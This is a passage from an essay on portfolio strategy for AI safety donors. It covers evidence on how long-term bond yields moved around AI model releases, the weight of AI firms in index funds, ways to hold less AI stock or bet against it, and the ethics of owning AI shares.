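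They then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. If the median forecast for general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted the release as news of faster progress, and if it moved later, as news of slower progress. The 17 releases counted as faster progress account for most of the fall in yields. Yields didn't change significantly around the 13 counted as slower progress.

That result is discouraging for a donor who wants a bet on slow progress, because long bonds gained on good news about AI and didn't gain on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the 15-day windows, the rank correlation is 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries and 0.43 for 30-year Treasuries, which means that yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier by the most. In the 30-day windows, the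 correlations for the same bonds drop to between 0.17 and 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The "slower" releases may not have been bad news, which would help explain why yields didn't rise. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist by 2040, even the slower releases raised the forecast by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the faster ones. So the sample has few real disappointments and can't show what bonds would do if AI progress stalled for years.

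The pattern remains if any single release is removed, including the one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when yields could have moved for other reasons. But removing two or three well-chosen dates can make it statistically insignificant. The direction for faster releases is the same in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much differently around releases than around random dates.

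Another economist, Daniel Björkegren, split the releases by whether the developer published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. According to Andrews and Farboodi, his *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. If that holds up, whether bonds gain or lose value when AI advances depends partly on which companies make the advances.

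### Did investors become more pessimistic about growth?

Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, less likely. Andrews and Farboodi estimate the size of each change. With θ at 2, each release would have cut either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of almost 1.5 points in annual growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

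Those totals are hard to believe, and the paper says the same about its model. It also tests the second reading separately. Extinction or limitless abundance would make every bond worthless, so a change in the odds of either should move the prices of a nominal bond and an inflation-linked bond of the same maturity by the same proportion. But the ratio of the two prices shifted around releases, marginally at a maturity of nine years and more clearly beyond that, so changed odds of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation.

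The growth reading conflicts with how much technology companies are investing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, with about double that forecast for 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so somebody must expect very fast growth. It seems more likely that the Ramsey rule leaves something out than that bond investors and technology executives simply disagree.

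### How fast AI could lower interest rates

One omission is uncertainty. Suppose people don't know the long-run growth rate, and their beliefs about it follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The yield on a T-year bond is then

$$r_T = \delta + \theta\mu - \tfrac12\theta^2\,T\,v.$$

The last term is *precautionary saving*, the extra saving people do when the future might be worse than they expect. It grows with T, so it matters most for long bonds. With θ at 2, raising expected growth from 2 to 6 percent adds 8 percentage points to the yield. But if people also become uncertain about growth, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, a 30-year bond yields no more than before.

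Uncertainty lowers interest rates only because some possible futures are bad. That bell curve includes about a one-in-seven chance that growth ends up below the old 2 percent. If AI instead had an even chance of raising growth to 10 percent and otherwise left it at 2, the same formula without the bell curve gives a 2.3-point rise in rates. A bond makes the same payment in every future, and people value that payment most in futures where they are poor. The effect on bonds therefore depends on whether investors think AI could make them poorer. Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model suggests that changes in uncertainty played little part in the falls they found, but it assumes that one typical investor sets all prices.

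The gains from AI may go to a few people. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which investors differ. In his results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. In models of this kind, people who own shares in the new economy get rich. The price of safe bonds may be set by people who own few shares and save more because they fear for their wages. The economist Ricardo Caballero makes a related argument that the winners also save a lot, because rich households spend a smaller part of their wealth, and some of their savings go into safe assets.

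Chow and colleagues had answered part of this in 2023. They argued that prices reflect the views of investors weighted by wealth, so a rich minority that expects to get much richer would still push rates up by not saving. They also doubted that growth of 30 percent could happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply is weaker if the rich minority hardly trades bonds, as in Maresca's model. The second depends on the growth rate, and 11 percent growth may well leave many people behind.

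Models by the same researcher can predict either higher or lower interest rates. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives because wealth will matter more afterwards, and this pushes rates up strongly well before any breakthrough. Companies also have to borrow to build data centres and robots, which should raise rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, makes the more basic objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings new kinds of goods, people have a reason to save for things that don't exist yet. Some models with new goods do combine rapid growth with flat or falling yields.

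People have no reason to save for extinction, but they have more reason to save for a disaster they expect to survive. An AI accident that wrecked the economy without killing everyone would probably lead investors to buy government bonds, and long-term bonds would then pay off in one of the worst scenarios with fast AI progress.

### The government's own bet on AI

All these arguments assume that the American government is certain to repay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, gives a different reason to question the pessimistic reading of falling yields. It argues that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the government's debts easier to carry, so good news about AI makes Treasuries safer and lowers their yields.

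If this is right, long-term Treasuries are close to the worst asset for a mission-leveraging donor, because they are already partly a bet on fast AI progress. Slow progress would leave the government with large debts and less growth to pay them. Investors would doubt its ability to repay, yields would rise, and the bonds would lose value just when the donor wanted them to gain.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Insurance against an American default didn't become systematically cheaper around the faster releases, as it should have if investors had started to trust the government more. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields widened around the slower releases, but it should have widened around the faster ones if the government alone had become safer. But AI news can also change how risky the companies are, so the gap is hard to interpret.

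*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, combines two of these channels. It argues that AI is good for bonds over the medium term, through precautionary saving and better public finances, even as it raises growth in the longer run. Long bonds could therefore gain while AI improves rapidly and fall once economic growth speeds up. In that case, a donor who spent early would find that the bet on slow progress had paid off even though progress was fast. Interest rates could still end up where the Ramsey rule predicts.

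### Nominal or inflation-linked

Inflation-linked bonds are a more direct bet on slow AI progress than nominal bonds, because the Ramsey rule is about real rates. If AI makes goods much cheaper to produce, and the central bank lets prices grow more slowly, a nominal bond's fixed dollars buy more. If fast progress raised the 30-year real rate by 3 points and lowered expected inflation by 2, a 30-year zero-coupon real bond would lose 59 percent of its value. The nominal one would lose only 26 percent, because its yield would rise by just one point. Nominal bonds would also gain less if slow progress had the opposite effect on rates and inflation.

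Nominal bonds also carry a risk if AI progress is slow. A government that had counted on AI-driven growth to pay its debts might tolerate more inflation if that growth didn't come. TIPS protect a donor against that inflation, as long as the government keeps paying.

The release data don't clearly favour nominal bonds or TIPS. Around releases that signalled slower progress, implied inflation (the gap between nominal and TIPS yields) fell at every maturity, which helped nominal bonds slightly. Around releases that signalled faster progress, it rose a little at short maturities and fell at long ones, but only the fall at the longest maturities was marginally significant. Yields on both types of bond fell when progress was faster, so switching between them wouldn't have produced a bet on slow progress.

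### How closely do long bonds track AI progress?

Long-term bond prices move mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2022 the US 30-year real interest rate rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent, which would cut the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 45 percent. Chow and colleagues considered inflation, the war in Ukraine and the central bank's response much more plausible causes than changing views of AI. A donor holding the bond as a bet on slow AI progress would have lost almost half the money without learning anything about AI.

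Andrews and Farboodi's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), had a similar result. It found that yields fell by more than 0.12 points around 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024. The moves were no larger than those around random dates, but they tended to go in the same direction. Andrews and Farboodi had instead expected large moves in no particular direction. If yields swing as much in weeks without a major release, AI news can explain only a small part of what happens to a long bond over a decade.

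The correlation between long-bond returns and AI progress that a donor should use is small, and its sign is uncertain. The Ramsey rule implies a negative correlation, while the release study found a positive one, around 0.4 to 0.6 in the few weeks when AI news is most concentrated and about 0.2 in wider windows. For a ten-year holding period, the evidence doesn't support a correlation much outside the range of −0.2 to 0.2.

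The mission term doesn't justify much of a tilt toward or away from long bonds. For a donor with R at 1/3, gamma at 2 and a long bond whose price has a volatility of 20 percent a year (a typical yield move of about 0.7 points), a correlation of −0.2 between the bond's returns and AI progress adds 9 percentage points of long bonds to the ordinary portfolio, and a correlation of 0.2 subtracts 9. Compared with no tilt, choosing the right one of these gains 0.03 percent a year, and choosing the wrong one loses 0.09 percent. The best guess for the correlation is close enough to zero that a donor should buy long bonds for the usual reasons, such as their yield and how they behave when shares fall, and not as a bet on slow AI progress.

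## What else pays off when AI progress is slow?

AI shares probably follow AI progress more closely than long-term bonds do, so the simplest way to have more money if progress is slow is to own fewer AI shares. Many donors own more of these shares than they realise, because AI companies now make up so much of ordinary index funds.

Six companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) made up 30.8 percent of the S&P 500 on 2 November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). By MSCI's (2026) weights for 30 October, the same six made up 22.4 percent of the MSCI World index, which covers 23 developed countries. Invesco's *Reassessing market concentration in the AI era* puts the ten largest companies at 37.3 percent of the S&P 500 in September, up from 18.1 percent a decade earlier.

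Not all of this is AI, since Apple mostly sells phones and Amazon runs an online shop. But the six also exclude other chip makers and the companies that power and cool data centres. Swedroe's *S&P 500's Diversification Mirage* reports an estimate by Kai Wu of Sparkline Capital that includes them and comes to 49 percent of the S&P 500, though it may predate this autumn's fall in AI shares. A donor with everything in a world index fund therefore has roughly a fifth of their money in AI, and one who holds only the S&P 500 has between 30 and 50 percent.

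### Ways to own less AI, or bet against it

| Method | Running cost | Worst loss | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI companies out of an index fund | Slightly higher fund fees, and perhaps tax on the sale | An ordinary stock market loss, plus missing an AI boom | Anyone |
| Sell AI shares short | A borrowing fee, dividends, and whatever the shares earn above cash | Unlimited | Investors with a margin account |
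| Buy put options on AI shares | Roughly 10 percent a year of the value covered | The price of the options | Investors whose broker allows options |
| Hold cash | The extra return that shares would have earned | Inflation | Anyone |
| Hold shares in unrelated industries | Little | An ordinary stock market loss | Anyone |
| Bet with individuals | Interest on the stake | The whole stake | People who trust each other, for small sums |

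**Leaving out AI companies** is enough for most donors who want to mission leverage. In the earlier calculation, a donor with R = 1/3, gamma = 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between AI shares and AI progress wanted 17 percentage points less in AI shares than an ordinary investor. Dropping all of the six companies except Apple from a world fund removes 16.75 points. The right reduction is smaller if the money goes into other shares, because they partly rise and fall with AI shares.

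A world fund that excluded the whole information technology sector would still have about 10.5 percent of its money in Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, because MSCI classes Amazon as a consumer company and the other two as communication services. Funds that give every company the same weight largely avoid this problem, because six companies out of 500 make up only about 1.2 percent of the fund. Buying shares outside the United States is less reliable. MSCI's emerging-markets index, which holds large Asian chip makers, fell 8 percent in October, while MSCI World fell less than 1 percent.

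Fund managers who owned less of the largest companies have had a good year. Mint's *Nvidia’s 31% Surge Exposes Wall Street’s Growing Stock Trap* reports that more than 80 percent of American large-company growth funds have beaten their index in 2026, and that nearly half the shares in the index rose while the index itself fell by more than 10 percent. Owning less hurt on 23 November, when Nvidia rose 31 percent in a day. A world fund without Nvidia would have missed at most 1.6 percentage points of return that day.

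**Short selling** means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. The seller profits if the price falls. Under the earlier portfolio formula, a leveraging donor who chooses between AI shares and cash should short AI shares only if the mission-correlated return ρσs is negative and larger in size than μ, the return the donor expects from AI shares above cash. For R = 1/3, a correlation of 0.5 and a volatility of 25 percent, ρσs is about −2.2 percent a year. A donor who expects AI shares to beat cash by 3 percentage points a year should therefore still own a few, whatever the value of gamma.

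Short selling is also dangerous in exactly the world that the donor is betting against. Suppose a donor with $1 million in cash shorts $200,000 of AI shares and leaves the position alone. If the shares rise tenfold, the donor loses $1.8 million, which is more than they had. A donor who keeps adjusting the short position to 20 percent of what they have left ends up, ignoring interest, with

$$\frac{W_T}{W_0}=S^{\,w}\,e^{\frac12 w(1-w)\sigma^2T},$$

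where S is the number of times the share price has multiplied and w, the fraction of the donor's money in the shares, is −0.2. With a volatility of 25 percent over ten years, a tenfold rise leaves this donor with about $0.59 million. But they gain only 7 percent if the shares halve, and lose 7 percent if the price ends where it started. Adjusting doesn't help with overnight jumps either, and Nvidia's 31 percent day would have cost a donor with a 20 percent short position in that company about 6 percent of their money.

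Funds that short a share usually reset every day, which keeps w at −1. If the share had a volatility of 60 percent and its price ended the year unchanged, such a fund would lose about 30 percent, so it is a poor way to bet on something that may take ten years to become clear.

**A put option** gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If AI shares rise tenfold, the owner loses only what the option cost, but staying covered means buying a new option each time one expires. A one-year put that lets the owner sell at today's price costs about 10 percent of the shares' value if their volatility is 25 percent, so covering $200,000 of AI shares costs about $20,000 a year.

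Puts are a bet on a sudden fall in prices. If AI shares slid smoothly to half their value over ten years, each year's put would pay about 7 percent of the share price and cost 10 percent, so the donor would lose money despite being right about the decline. AI progress could plausibly disappoint this way, through a boom that fades slowly.

**Cash** pays about the same whether AI progress is fast or slow, so moving money from AI shares into cash gives the donor relatively more when progress is slow. However, short-term deposits will pay more under fast progress if it raises interest rates, as the Ramsey rule predicts. Inflation is the main risk, and American consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026.

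Shares in unrelated industries, such as food or medicine, earn more than cash on average, but many companies in those industries may also benefit from fast AI progress. Shares in companies that AI threatens to replace, which may include some software firms, are a more direct bet on slow progress. When the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on its bets against software companies this summer, investors who owned those companies gained.

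**Bets with individuals** can pay out directly on AI progress rather than on share prices, but it is hard to find someone to take the other side. A person who expects AI to transform or destroy the world by 2030 has no use for winnings in 2033, so the sceptic usually pays first. In one public example, the sceptic handed over €10,000, and the pessimist promised to pay back about double if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027.

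For a donor who wants money if AI progress is slow, this is a loan on very good terms. Suppose it runs for three years, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and cash would earn 12 percent in total. The donor would expect to get back 1.6 times the stake, versus 1.12 times from cash. But a 30 percent risk that the borrower doesn't pay would wipe out the advantage, and a bet with a stranger in another country is hard to enforce. Stakes also tend to be small, with offers on one forum ranging from $100 to $10,000, so a foundation couldn't move much of its endowment this way.

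### Share prices can fall while AI improves

Donors can't buy AI progress itself. *Mission Hedgers Want to Hedge Quantity, Not Price* (Dickens, 2021) describes a similar problem with oil. A climate donor wants more money when people burn more oil, but can only bet on its price. If demand rises because people own more cars, price and quantity rise together. But if companies discover a new oil field, people burn more oil and the price falls, so a donor who bet on a high price loses money just when climate change gets worse.

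Shares add more steps. More oil burned has to turn into revenue, revenue into profit, profit into payments to shareholders, and those payments into a higher return than investors expected. Dickens thought the link could weaken at every step, yet he found that an energy fund had a correlation of 0.85 with world oil consumption, compared with 0.67 for oil futures. The correlation for the whole S&P 500 was 0.83, which suggests the figures mostly reflect pairs of series that both grew for thirty years. A different set of data on oil prices and production gave a correlation of −0.21, and he ended the essay by saying he was confused.

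Something similar to the new oil field happened in AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent as investors worried that AI developers would need fewer expensive chips. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

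DeepSeek's release was a sign of faster AI progress, since it meant that more companies could build strong models. Yet Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent in a day, so a donor who had shorted it as a bet on slow progress would have profited from evidence of faster progress. Apple and Meta rose that day, presumably because cheaper models help companies that use them. A donor who bets against AI should therefore spread the bet across many companies, although it could still pay off when progress is fast.

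In the much larger crash of autumn 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). In the same period, Nvidia reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. The table compares some of Nvidia's large share price moves with what the news implied about AI progress. The November figures come from Bomey and Mint, and the December figure comes from Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

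| Date | News | Nvidia's shares | What the news implied about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | −17% | Faster |
| 20 November 2026 | Investigation of Nvidia's accounts, weak trading in Anthropic's new shares | −14% | Very little |
| 23 November 2026 | Jensen Huang returns as chief executive | +31% | Very little |
| 4 December 2026 | Reports that OpenAI is behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia may delay a filing | Nearly −8% | Perhaps slower, if less revenue means fewer chips |

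Some of the other causes do affect the speed of progress. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links an earlier fall to the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Fewer data centres would probably slow progress, as would tighter credit.

A contract that paid out on AI progress itself would avoid these problems, but it would need buyers and sellers. A comment under Dickens's essay notes that almost everyone is exposed to house prices, yet on most days nobody trades the main American contract on them.

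### A crash and a slow-progress world overlap only in part

AI shares can crash while AI progress continues, as the DeepSeek episode suggests. Progress can also be slow without a crash, because AI companies might earn good profits from ordinary software for decades.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AI shares crash in 70 percent of slow worlds and 30 percent of fast ones. The donor from the first example has $1 million and an R of 1/3. A bet on slow progress itself, which paid $1.5 million if progress was slow and $0.5 million if it was fast, raised the expected good from 2 million units to 2.5 million. A bet on a crash would instead pay $1.5 million after a crash and $0.5 million without one, for an average of $1.2 million in slow worlds and $0.8 million in fast ones. The expected good would then be 2.2 million units, so the donor would keep two-fifths of the gain,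 or less if each extra dollar did less good than the last.

A crash can also slow AI progress by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI. This modest delay may not apply this time. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $91 billion by selling shares in the middle of the crash. Anthropic keeps that money whatever happens to the share price.

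### What a crash does to safety funding

Todd was mainly worried about funding. A crash in AI shares would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling too, so safety donors' capital might halve. He also expected the public to dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists. Policy would become harder to change, and cuts to projects would hurt morale. But the risks would probably be falling at the same time, because AI would take longer to arrive.

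He put the chance of Nvidia halving within a year at about 15 percent, based on option prices. Nvidia's shares fell 49 percent within the past year, from a high of $243.37 to a low of $124.50, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, and were at $143.78 on 25 November. The seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to The Standard.

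The safety field's own funding has held up better so far, because it depends much more on Anthropic than on Nvidia. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, below their first-day high of $115.10 but above the $83 offering price. Its employees and early investors can't sell freely until their lock-up periods end, so their donations will depend more on the price then than on the price now.

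Donor crowding supports assets that pay off in a crash more directly than assets that pay off when progress is slow. If other donors' spending halves and gamma is 1, each remaining safety dollar does twice as much good, whether or not progress has slowed. A donor who sold AI shares before the crash can then fill part of the gap even if progress stays fast. Ideally these assets would gain when Anthropic's share price falls, but only a small part of Anthropic's shares trade publicly, which tends to make them expensive to borrow, so avoiding the shares is much easier than betting against them.

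### The ethical case for selling AI shares

Some people think AI safety donors shouldn't own AI shares even if portfolio theory recommends it, partly because buying shares pushes up their price. A higher price lets a company raise money more cheaply, buy other companies with its own shares and attract staff, so the donor would be speeding up the AI progress they want to slow down.

This effect is tiny for a large listed company, as Hillebrandt argued about oil shares. Nvidia's publicly traded shares were worth $4.7 trillion at the end of October, so a $1 million sale is about one part in 4.7 million. Even if every dollar sold cut the company's value by $5, the price would fall by only a ten-thousandth of a percent. Hillebrandt's exception for start-ups also applies when a company first sells shares to the public, because the company itself receives the money.

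The other reason is conflict of interest, which doesn't depend on moving the share price. A donor who expects to give away a fortune in AI shares has a motive to oppose a pause in AI development, or to believe there is plenty of time left to sell. Holding the shares in a charitable account removes the personal profit, but the donor still wants more to give. Outsiders may also doubt a safety organisation's advice if its funders profit from the companies it criticises. These problems are hard to measure, but they could do much more harm than the effect on share prices, especially if the donor influences policy.

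One defence of keeping the shares relies on an outdated estimate of the gain a donor would miss by selling them. If AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market to 50, they would beat the index about tenfold, and a donor without extra AI shares would miss most of that gain in the worlds where AI matters most. But the six technology companies are already 22 percent of the MSCI World index, so growing to 50 percent would mean beating it by a factor of about 2.2. The missed gain also matters less to a donor who thinks money does less good in those worlds.

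Mission leveraging and the ethical objection are both reasons for a donor to sell AI shares. They conflict only once the donor has none left, when mission leveraging would mean selling short. A donor who sells short has the opposite conflict of interest, because they profit if AI companies fail. That would be awkward for someone who funds campaigns for stricter regulation.

The conflict-of-interest objection counts against mission hedging from the start. For a donor who thinks R is between 0.5 and 5, the earlier estimate of the gain from hedging was about 0.03 percent a year, or $300 on $1 million. Someone who takes the conflict at all seriously could easily decide that $300 isn't worth it. At R = 10 the estimated gain was 0.83 percent, or $8,300 a year, which makes the choice harder.
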